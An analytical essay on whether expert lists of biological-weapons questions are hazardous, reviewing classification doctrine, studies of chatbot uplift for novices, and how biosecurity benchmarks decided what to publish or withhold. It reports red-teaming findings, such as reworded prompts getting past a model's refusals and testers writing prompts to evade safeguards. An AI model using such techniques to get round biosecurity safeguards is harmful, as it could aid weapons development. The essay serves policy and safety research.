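Quist (1991), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, disputed the compilation argument in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. He argued that if unclassified items reveal a secret when someone puts them together, officials should have classified at least one of them, because otherwise an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. He didn't think the effort of collecting them changed this. He made an exception when the compiler adds something of substance, such as an expert's judgement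 about which information to include. Even then, he would classify the result only if the addition was sensitive, alone or combined with the rest.

The expert judgement behind a list of questions seems a better reason to protect it than the fact that it is a list. A specialist's selection might deserve protection because an adversary with access to the same textbooks wouldn't have the specialist's judgement. By this standard, a clerk's collection of textbook questions would deserve no protection, however long it took to assemble.

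### The questions an enemy would ask

Military planners also write lists of questions that an adversary would like to answer. The US Army calls them "essential elements of friendly information". The Department of the Army's *Operations Security (OPSEC)* (2007) lists examples such as when and where an operation will take place. It classes the answers as critical information, meaning facts that an adversary could use to disrupt the mission.

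The regulation recommends questions as a way to *share* a list, though it can look like a precedent for keeping questions secret. A commander who turns each secret into a question can tell the whole unit what to protect without telling them the secrets. The Department of the Army issued a major revision, *Operations Security*, in 2014, but the reasoning in the earlier edition is a good argument for the view that questions without answers are safe.

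Practice varies, partly because organisations use the same names for different lists. A US Army Europe memorandum (USAREUR, 2020) applied the Army's term to a list that provides answers, some of them classified. Sandia National Laboratories keeps its lists of critical topics on a restricted network. It warns staff that the lists often include topics they wouldn't consider sensitive, and that a topic's presence on a list means the information is valuable to an adversary. The choice of topics can therefore disclose information, whether the entries are questions or statements.

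The Army can circulate "When does the operation begin?" because any competent enemy is already asking it. *The Intelligence Threat*, an appendix on how adversaries gather intelligence, describes a process that starts with a commander's questions, so an enemy commander has his own list. The question also presupposes very little. By contrast, an enemy who read "Why do our radios fail when it rains?" would learn that the radios fail in rain and could wait for bad weather.

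## Does a question list still matter when chatbots can answer it, or write it?

A question can reveal something useful by itself, such as that an enemy's radios fail in the rain, but most questions on a specialist's list are useless to a beginner until somebody answers them. Chatbots now answer many of them readily, which could make the lists more hazardous because knowing what to ask becomes the scarce part. If chatbots can also write such questions, the lists could become less hazardous, because anyone could get a rough equivalent.

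A small calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose a man with no training wants to repair a church clock, and a clockmaker has listed the 20 questions he will have to settle. Let L be the number of questions on the list, M the number he would have asked without it, and a the share of questions to which he can find an answer. The list then gives him:

extra answers = a × (L − M)

| What he has besides the list | a | M | Extra answers from the list |
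|---|---|---|---|
| A library | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| A chatbot that answers almost anything | 95% | 4 | 15.2 |
| A chatbot that also suggests 12 of the questions | 95% | 16 | 3.8 |

In this example, the list becomes almost four times as useful when answers are easy to get, but a chatbot that suggests questions eliminates that gain. The numbers are invented and the formula assumes every answer is correct, but the formula still shows what people disagree about. Those who worry about the lists think a is high and M is low, at least for beginners.

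### How readily chatbots answer

BioTIER gives an estimate of *a* for someone who can choose among many chatbots. Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if a model refused it in at most six of its ten runs. By that standard, the most permissive of the 52 models answered 379 of the 398 prompts in BioTIER-refuse, or 95.2%. Adding a second permissive model brought the total to 384, and six models together reached 388, with no further gain from the other 46.

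An attacker who found the most permissive model would therefore have little need to try others, and the caution of other companies would make little difference to him. Every model refused the remaining ten prompts in at least seven runs out of ten, and nine of those prompts came from the Catastrophe Avoidance set. Asking repeatedly would have helped even with these, since only four prompts drew a refusal from every model in every run.

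Someone using only the leading commercial models would have done worse. In July 2026, the team retested one model from each of four major companies. Together, the models answered about 60% of the prompts, and one of them added nothing to the total.

BioTIER doesn't check answers for accuracy or usefulness, and the models that answer most readily are often not the most capable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are over-represented among the most permissive models. Marshall and colleagues note that they are improving but still trail the best closed models. Many of the 379 answers could mislead a beginner. The share of *correct* answers is the number that matters, and nobody has published it for this set. The test also used single messages and didn't try to trick the models, so it may understate what the stricter models would reveal to a determined user.

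An expert's opinion of the answers is better evidence of their quality than a count of refusals. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, obtained troubling information about biological attacks from three companies' chatbots. Esvelt shared some of the conversations but considered others too dangerous to share, which suggests that at least some of the answers are good. However, Esvelt knows what to ask, so his experience doesn't show that a beginner would have had the same conversations.

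### How well models write questions

Models can produce technical questions in bulk. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology by removing related documents from their training text. To test whether such a model could still answer a question if the user supplied the relevant paper, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had it write a multiple-choice question about biological threats from each. Each question was supposed to have one correct answer that experts would know and that non-experts would find hard to identify without the abstract but trivial with it.

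The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering therefore offers limited protection against a user who can find the right document, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a user could also read it himself.

The paper's appendix gives some idea of what O'Brien and colleagues thought was sensitive. They printed the instructions they had used to generate the questions, but redacted parts of two other prompts, which told a model to rewrite biology passages so that they were no longer true. Each of these prompts included an example of a passage before and after rewriting, and they blacked out the original but left the false version in print. They evidently worried more about a paragraph of accurate biology than about a method for writing thousands of questions. They said they made the redactions out of an "abundance of caution", so the choice is only weak evidence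 that the passages were dangerous.

The 1,000 questions are also a weaker substitute for an expert's list than they may seem. The abstracts came from 24,453 documents collected for the WMDP benchmark, and researchers have to apply for access to that collection. The model wrote the questions, but people had already decided which papers were relevant. A beginner with the same chatbot would have to find the papers himself, and he might not be able to.

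Abstracts are also a poor source for some of the most valuable questions, because they mostly report what worked. A specialist with years of laboratory experience also knows what tends to go wrong, and can ask about a failure that no abstract mentions. O'Brien and colleagues asked for challenging questions with answers in the text. That suits an exam, but a hard exam question may concern a detail that doesn't matter to someone trying to build something.

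Readers of a generated list also can't tell from it which questions to take seriously. A thousand questions of unknown importance could make the useful ones hard to find, as the textbook methods did when the master locksmith padded his list. The BioTIER team had specialists do the writing, but it may have done so more because it wanted realistic prompts than because it doubted the models, so this doesn't prove that a model would have chosen worse.

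Expert selection is expensive, which is some evidence that it's hard to replace. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests. They expect hazardous material to be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless stand-ins, because it would take more expertise. They also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the harm it could do.

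A more direct test of M would give a capable model no papers and see what it came up with. OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-6.2 Astra and described it in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI kept the details private because they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

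This gives limited support to the view that expert questions are still hard to replace, because the study was a pilot with two experts and looked for new threats. A list of questions can be useful without being original, and a chatbot that couldn't identify new threats might still list the places where work in biology usually goes wrong. The experts' verdict gives little indication of how well the model would do that.

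OpenAI has also begun to test whether its models can identify promising research questions. According to Turner, an evaluation called Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model is given a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help a researcher decide what to test next. If that ability carried over to weapons, an expert's selection of questions would be much less scarce, and so less valuable.

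In cybersecurity, a list of expert questions may already matter less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used teams of AI agents to explore networks, break in and remove data. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material, while the agents handled most of the steps between. Someone who can give an agent a goal doesn't need to know every question the agent must answer along the way. With software, an agent can also tell quickly whether an attempt has worked and easily try again, whereas an attempt with a living culture may take days to give a result.

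### What stops novices

If missing questions are the main obstacle, people with good chatbots and no list should still struggle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory during the summer of 2025. Five tasks modelled parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have both the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

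Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, so they had to work out for themselves what to ask. Nobody explained the equipment, and the list of available materials included some they didn't need.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, chatbots made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

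The experiment is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 chatbots, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. Its designers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with chatbots. So few people in either group finished that the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what follow-up questions to ask, as someone worried about question lists would predict, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the chatbots more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so asking more questions apparently did not make up for asking poor ones.

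Other results suggest different obstacles. In a DNA assembly task, the chatbots often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Their users requested materials sooner than the other group did but were no more likely to request the right ones. Either better questions or better answers might have helped. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. A list of questions can't show people how a careful worker handles a flask.

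Researchers disagree about how much practical skill matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined individual can sometimes overcome practical difficulties, but a single case in chemistry is weak evidence of how often people would succeed in biology. The laboratory experiment gives their view some support, because novices did much better at growing cells than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without chatbots.

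### When somebody supplies the questions

Chatbots helped novices much more in a study where the researchers supplied the questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological experience difficult computer-based problems from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science or engineering background worked on multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between having access to chatbots and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, took on longer tasks and usually completed one each. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

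Access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The odds of a correct answer became 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without. Human experts with internet access scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks where the two groups could be compared.

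Chatbots alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the chatbots averaged 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. In such cases, a novice would have done better by pasting in the question and copying the reply. This is the strongest reason in either study to worry about expert questions, because someone who has the question may need very little expertise to get a good answer.

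Using a chatbot's answer is harder than getting one. Even participants with chatbots who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45%. If that carried over to a laboratory, a novice could spend weeks acting on a wrong answer he was certain was right. Safeguards were less of an obstacle, as 89.6% of the participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty with them.

Chatbots showed no benefit on one task, a long virology exercise. People without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the exercise was based, and they think this removed most of the chatbots' advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. That would fit the idea that finding the right starting point is a large part of the work. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers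 accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions.

Comparing the two studies doesn't establish that a lack of expert questions is what limits novices. Novices with only a goal gained little from chatbots and those with expert questions gained a lot, but the studies also differed in almost everything else. One required people to keep cells alive, while the other mostly required them to choose or write an answer. An experiment could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the task by adding a third group to the laboratory trial, with both the chatbots and an expert's list of questions.

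Zhang and colleagues recognised that their findings could be an attention hazard, because malicious readers could learn from them that a chatbot can replace some of the expertise they lack. They published anyway because they thought hiding the result would obscure a rapidly changing risk and slow the development of governance, training and access controls. They reported overall results and left out operational detail. Their reasons for publishing support releasing the finding more than releasing the questions behind it. A government deciding whether to regulate chatbots needs to know how much the novices improved, but does not need the text of each virology problem.

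### Scientists who already know what to ask

A trained scientist needs a question list much less than a novice does. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude contributed |
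|---|---|
| Altering the properties of a virus | Editing of research documents, after classifiers had blocked help with a grant application |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Data analysis, study design and editing, all from weaker models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising their properties |
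| Toxins and a viral protein | Help with computational redesign and with progress reports |

The scientists already had a research field and a reason for asking when they turned to the chatbot, so an outside expert's list of questions would probably have added little beyond showing them what other specialists considered dangerous. The model helped them mainly by doing some of their work. Anthropic describes the help in the second case as mainly clerical and thinks it made a limited difference, partly because its classifiers had confined the researcher to weaker models.

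The grant application on immune evasion is harder to fit into that picture. Claude drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. A hypothesis is close to a research question, so Claude helped decide what to investigate as well as how. The user had already supplied the subject and the context of a specialised laboratory, which made this easier than starting from nothing, but the case shows that a model can contribute to the questions when an expert is guiding it.

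Claude's classifiers let through most of the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was intentional because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. It argues that no classifier can reliably infer a scientist's intentions from technical requests, and that only users it has vetted should get the most advanced biological help. Refusal data written for novices may therefore not represent the requests a sophisticated attacker would make.

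Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such research is. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also doesn't treat the cases as evidence that Claude is about to help somebody produce a biological weapon.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions. Both studies of novices included Claude Opus 4, so their results come from a generation of models that Anthropic considered much less capable of this kind of help.

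## Why have some authors published their questions?

Better chatbots make an expert's questions more useful both to attackers and to outside researchers who want to check the safeguards. In 2024, Li and colleagues tried to help only the researchers. They published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark with an unusually full account of what they had left out. The questions are multiple-choice, so the release included the correct answers.

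### Where WMDP drew the line

Li and colleagues objected that companies and governments were testing models for dangerous knowledge in private. Other scientists couldn't improve tests they hadn't seen. Each private test also covered only a few routes to a weapon, so a reassuring result was weak evidence that a model was safe. People working on unlearning had no shared way to measure their progress. But Li and colleagues accepted that a dataset of sensitive information would make attackers more capable, and that an open benchmark couldn't list every area of dual-use biology.

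Li and colleagues presented a version of the benchmark with 3,668 questions at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024. The longer version described here has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry.

The team started from its threat models and consulted outside biosecurity experts about which biological subjects to cover. It treated the stages of an attack differently. For the release of a pathogen, it used questions about historical weapons programmes and deliberately added nothing about pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

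The team then wrote proxy questions, which stand in for questions that would be hazardous. Suppose the police want to know which printers could forge a banknote, but don't want to circulate questions about forgery. They could ask about making watermarked paper, which a forger has to learn first. They could also ask about printing postage stamps, which is a similar craft, or about mixing ink, which is one part of the job. WMDP calls these precursors, neighbours and components, respectively.

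At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of these concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. With lawyers' help, the team also had the benchmark assessed for compliance with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

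This was a cautious way to judge single questions, but it was less likely to catch a compilation effect. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and said their filtering addressed this. Leaving out whole subjects probably helped more with this problem than checking individual questions. But they published the number of questions in each category, and several chemistry and cybersecurity categories correspond to stages of an attack.

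They also argued that much of the practical biology was easy to find online. That reduces the risk but leaves an attention hazard. They let anyone download the biology questions but restricted access to the collection of papers behind them, so they seem to have worried more about the papers.

### The 122 questions that stayed private

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, kept them as a private test, and used them to check whether the public questions were good stand-ins for them. They gave both sets to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, then applied their unlearning method and tested the models again. On the public biology questions, Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

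This suggests that researchers who want to measure a model's biological knowledge don't need the removed questions. Anyone using the public set would have reached much the same conclusion about these two models. However, a score of 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The scores after unlearning are weaker evidence than they look, because the method also removed ordinary knowledge. Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions from a general knowledge test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. A model that has lost its general knowledge of virology will also fail hazardous virology questions, even if the public questions only loosely resemble the private ones.

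The experiment also gives little indication of whether the public questions are safe. It measured what models know, not what people could learn from reading the questions. WMDP's public questions could predict scores on the hazardous ones without teaching an attacker anything, just as pupils who do well in French vocabulary tests often do well in grammar tests, though nobody learns grammar from a vocabulary list. They could also predict those scores because they are uncomfortably close to the hazardous material. The models' scores would look the same either way, so the case for safety depends on the experts' judgement, which the experiment didn't test.

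### Prompts written as harmful requests

Proxy questions are a poor test of refusal, because a model should usually answer a harmless question. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of WMDP. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that developers may not intend their safeguards to block WMDP's questions. Both papers therefore introduce sets of requests that a model should refuse. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for protein toxins with SPIKE-Bench.

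| | FORTRESS | SoSBench | SPIKE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 500 public, over 500 private | 3,000 | 631 |
| Subjects | Weapons, political violence and crime | Six fields, including chemistry, biology and psychology | Protein toxins |
| Who wrote them | Experienced human testers | A language model, starting from templates and terms chosen by experts | Language models |
| Source material | Categories based on US and international law | Terms from regulations and official classifications | Entries in UniProt, a public protein database |
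| Access to the prompts | Open to anyone for the public half | Gated, for verified researchers | Gated, with individual review |

All three papers announce a release, but only FORTRESS published harmful prompts that anyone can read. FORTRESS is by Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their testers spent just under four weeks in spring 2025 probing leading models, then wrote prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards. An independent expert reviewed each prompt. Knight and colleagues used only unclassified information and said they were publishing to give policymakers and researchers a clear understanding of the risks.

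Scale AI puts the total at more than 1,010 prompts. Knight and colleagues are saving the private ones for later release, and their stated reason is protecting the test, not any greater danger from those prompts.

For each harmful prompt, the public half of FORTRESS also includes four to seven yes-or-no questions, written by experts, that a language model can use to grade replies. A grading question for a cake recipe might be "Does the reply say to chill the glaze first?", which tells the reader what a good answer contains. How much FORTRESS's grading questions reveal depends on their wording, but publishing them with the prompts is closer to publishing reference answers than publishing the prompts alone.

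SoSBench relied much less on human writers. Experts took hazardous terms from documents such as a fire-safety standard and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They collected synonyms and chemical formulas from public databases and inserted them all into templates for harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini then wrote variations. The team tried each prompt on three small models to see whether it could produce a reply that a safety classifier judged harmful.

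Jiang and colleagues hoped exposing failures would lead developers to fix them. They argued that the prompts contain no more harmful detail than the open sources they came from, but still thought the prompts could be misused and limited access to verified researchers. However, the paper's appendix includes the instructions GPT-4o-mini followed to write new harmful prompts. A reader could use these instructions to produce a roughly similar set, so restricting access protects the specific prompts more than the method for writing them.

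Quan and colleagues discuss the dangers of their own benchmark at greater length. SPIKE-Bench has models design proteins, then uses prediction software to estimate whether they resemble working toxins. The scoring code is public, but applicants for the prompts must agree not to redistribute them or use them to produce biological agents. The researchers also do not publish model-generated proteins that pass the screening. They consider the remaining risk justified because people can already exploit the gap in safeguards with public tools, while defenders lack an equivalent.

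On dual use, the team worries specifically that the scoring code could help someone choose between candidate proteins, because it gives each one a pass or a fail. Yet the code is the part that anyone can download. The team answers that the code uses only existing public prediction tools, so it probably adds little. But a similar argument would apply to the prompts, which come from a public database.

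Restricting access makes more sense for the prompts in the collection that were reworded to test whether safeguards still hold. One model refused 97.5% of the original prompts, but when the team tried 50 reworded ones, 52% produced a protein that passed the screening. Those prompts reveal a weakness in a safeguard as well as something about biology, and anyone could try them immediately. There is a separate dispute over whether hiding them would be security through obscurity.

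Other researchers are building similar collections. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety, cites several, including SafeSci, ChemSafetyBench and SciSafeEval. The more of these sets are public, the less another of the same type adds to what an attacker can already read.

### Public sources and expert experience

A prompt built from a regulation usually reveals much less than an expert's question about why something fails. A clerk with the official list of protected birds could write "How do I catch this one without being noticed?" beside every name without knowing anything about birds. A poacher who read the result would learn only which birds are protected, which the government has already published. He would learn more from a gamekeeper's question about why a certain trap fails on frosty mornings.

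Compiling SoSBench was mostly clerical work. Regulators had already chosen the substances and diseases it covers, and the added difficulty often comes from replacing a familiar name with a formula or technical synonym. The expertise is mostly in the answers, which SoSBench doesn't include. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts, it rated only 9.8% as needing specialist knowledge to understand, but 56.8% as needing it to answer.

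SoSBench's prompt filtering also makes it an imperfect substitute for an expert's list. The team excludes a question about a term if none of the small models gives a harmful reply to any version of it. Jiang and colleagues reason that a stronger model would either refuse such a question or lack the knowledge to answer it. That may have been reasonable for the models of 2025, but the filter probably removes questions that only a very capable model could answer, which are the ones a specialist is most useful for writing.

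SPIKE-Bench is closer to being an information hazard. Its facts come from a public database, but language models turned each entry into a design task with detailed requirements. A beginner might struggle to write such a task himself, even with the database. However, he could ask a chatbot to write it, as Quan and colleagues did, so the benchmark saves him some work without giving him anything that depends on years of laboratory experience.

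Describing FORTRESS as "based on law" can be misleading, because its categories came from law but its prompts came from human testers. These testers specialised in persuading chatbots to comply, which is different from knowing where a laboratory procedure usually fails. Knight and colleagues list only 30 of the 500 public prompts under biology, so FORTRESS would offer little to someone seeking a biologist's judgement.

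Specialists wrote WMDP's questions, and Li and colleagues say that some of them test tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot experiments. So some expert troubleshooting questions are already public, along with their answers. But before publication, other experts read each question and removed those they considered sensitive. WMDP is therefore a good precedent for publishing the questions that remain after such a review, but not for publishing a specialist's whole list.

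### What outsiders have done with the questions

Some evidence supports the argument that publication helps research. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) used WMDP to test both scientific and general-purpose models, and found that many of them knew a lot of the potentially harmful material. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which has 1,235 adversarial tasks, uses the same combination of harmful prompts, harmless counterparts and grading questions to compare English with Korean, and American settings with Korean ones. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, also makes these sets easy to use. Its *FORTRESS* page gives a one-line command for running the prompts on a chosen model, and its *SOS BENCH* page does the same for Jiang and colleagues' set.

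Outsiders can also discover that a published method works less well than its inventors hoped. Jiang and colleagues tested the unlearning method from the shorter version of WMDP against their own harmful requests. For one model, the share of biology prompts that led to a violation fell from 79.2% to 57.2%. Across all six subjects it fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%, and the model did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. This finding usefully corrects the idea that a low WMDP score means a model is safe, though the test relied more on the published method than on the questions.

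Many of these benefits don't require open access to the prompts. Knight and colleagues could have reported how 26 models performed while keeping every prompt private, and a researcher who wants to rerun SoSBench can apply for access. Open access mainly helps people whose applications would be rejected or who would never apply, such as students, small companies and researchers without a well-known institution. It also lets anybody check whether the prompts measure what their authors claim. These advantages are real but smaller than the benefits of the research as a whole.

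Developers may also be able to build some defences without an expert's list. Quan and colleagues trained a small classifier on 300 prompts about toxin design and 300 harmless ones about ordinary proteins, all drawn from the public database. It blocked 98.9% of the SPIKE-Bench prompts, none of which it had seen in training, and wrongly blocked 1% of a separate group of harmless prompts. This is encouraging for a small developer who can't obtain a restricted benchmark, but the training and test prompts came from the same database, and the benchmark mainly uses a single English template. When the team disguised the requests as legitimate research, the classifier caught 92%. The experiment didn't include any questions written by specialists, which might differ even more from the training prompts.

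### Why a lack of reported misuse proves little

The papers behind these four sets document no case of an attacker using the questions, but they could hardly have done so, because each paper announced its set. WMDP has been available since 2024, which is long enough for many researchers to use it but too short to give much evidence about rare disasters.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that serious biological attacks would occur once every 20 years on average if nobody published any questions, and that publication doubles the rate. These numbers are invented, and a doubling would be a very large effect. If attacks occur independently, the probability of seeing none in a given period is:

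P(no attacks) = e^(−rate × years)

| | Attacks per year | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Without published questions | 0.05 | 90% |
| With published questions | 0.10 | 82% |

If the questions are harmless, two years without an incident are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as they would be if the questions doubled the danger. Someone who was undecided should remain almost undecided.

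Even this calculation depends on people noticing an attack and connecting it to the questions. Someone who abandons a project after six months may never come to anyone's attention. If the police catch an attacker, they may find chatbot conversations and scientific papers without learning that a benchmark first gave him the idea, because reading a public question leaves much less evidence than buying equipment.

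The published sets are also an unrepresentative sample. WMDP's experts removed the questions that worried them, and SoSBench and SPIKE-Bench restrict access to their prompts. If nobody ever misuses these sets, the precautions may be the reason, so the absence of misuse would be weak evidence of what might happen if someone released a specialist's unfiltered list. Restricting access could provide better evidence in future, because the owners can keep a record of applicants, which investigators could consult after an incident.

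## Why have others withheld their questions?

Li and colleagues explained at length which questions they left out of WMDP and why. Groups that keep most of their questions private tend to explain much less, and some offer only a phrase. Several of their reasons would apply just as well to harmless questions, so those need to be separated from the reasons specific to dangerous ones.

### BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal

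Marshall and colleagues publish BioTIER's themes and counts, but only a few sample prompts. They offer the rest "upon reasonable request" to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. This restriction also covers the 144 prompts that every model is supposed to answer. They argue in detail that models should refuse hazardous requests, but not that the requests themselves should stay private. The only risk of sharing they discuss is that developers and researchers who get the prompts might train on them.

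BioSecBench-Refusal is more restricted. Wintermute and colleagues published two of its 107 tasks, one legitimate and one hazardous. They cite "accepted biosecurity research practice" for restricting access to the full set, but don't say what that practice is or why it applies. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a launch post from one of the companies behind the benchmark, doesn't mention the restriction.

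An argument for secrecy would have been most useful for the 61 tasks that Wintermute and colleagues call Routine, which are based on published research. They point out that a model that refuses one of these tasks is stricter than the journals that printed the methods. Withholding the tasks is also stricter than the journals were. The Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe in the researchers' view, and the 61 together might reveal something that the separate articles don't, but Wintermute and colleagues give neither as a reason for secrecy.

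This secrecy makes results harder to check. Depending on the model and the software running it, AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination of model and software refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often. Biologists whose own requests keep getting blocked would want to check that finding, but they can't do so properly with two examples.

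The hazardous tasks might be easier to share than they seem, because the danger is in the attached data files and the prompts are worded to look innocent. The public version of the one hazardous example has a prompt and some descriptive labels. Wintermute and colleagues could perhaps release the others in the same form and restrict only the files.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI withheld the research tasks and scoring rubric used in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) because of information hazards, although it printed one task and a few scoring criteria as examples. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and rubric. In the study, 50 biology experts and 50 students each attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other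 half also had GPT-4.

Participants in OpenAI's study had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The experts worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones, and some of them used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI also kept the number of participants low, partly because every repetition of the study would teach more people about biological threats.

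Most of these measures protect against what people might learn by spending hours finding the answers, so they are little evidence of whether reading five questions is dangerous. OpenAI used a different organism and process for each task so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a particular weapon. This precaution weakens the case for withholding the questions, because it removed much of the compilation effect, which would otherwise have been the best reason to keep such a short list private.

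OpenAI also found that detailed protocols and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. This could mean that publishing the tasks would have added little, but easily found answers also make a list of questions more useful. The study can't show which effect is larger, because everyone in it received the questions.

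GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The most developed argument for withholding comes from three papers published in December 2025 by two companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. The papers describe the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 prompts for estimating how much a model would help someone carry out an attack with bacteria.

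In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) divided the structure of an attack into nine categories and 27 smaller elements with help from ten experts, then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might need to complete. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions about those tasks. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

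Ackerman and colleagues give the number of tasks and questions in each category, along with a few examples. They considered the categories and elements too abstract to add much to the existing literature, but restricted the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a step-by-step "blueprint" for an attack. After an information hazard review, they also removed the details of the last four categories from the public version. They say they don't know how much the full structure would help an attacker, and that a formal assessment should come before any wide release.

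This is a real argument, but it applies much more to the ordered tasks than to the questions. In the project, people without biological training could contribute questions once somebody had given them a task and, often, some hints. Anyone who obtained the task list could probably do the same, or ask a chatbot to. Someone who obtained the questions in random order would have to reconstruct the tasks, which took ten experts to compile, although having more than a thousand questions might make that possible.

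The paper also uses the word "blueprint" for the structure's main advantage, its coverage of the whole process of an attack. An evaluator wants that coverage because a model that answers only a quarter of a test's questions could still be dangerous if those answers add up to complete instructions for one task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, has the same difficulty, because its design principles include both minimising information hazards and having tasks that match the steps of a route to harm. OpenAI had avoided such a connected route by spreading its tasks over different organisms.

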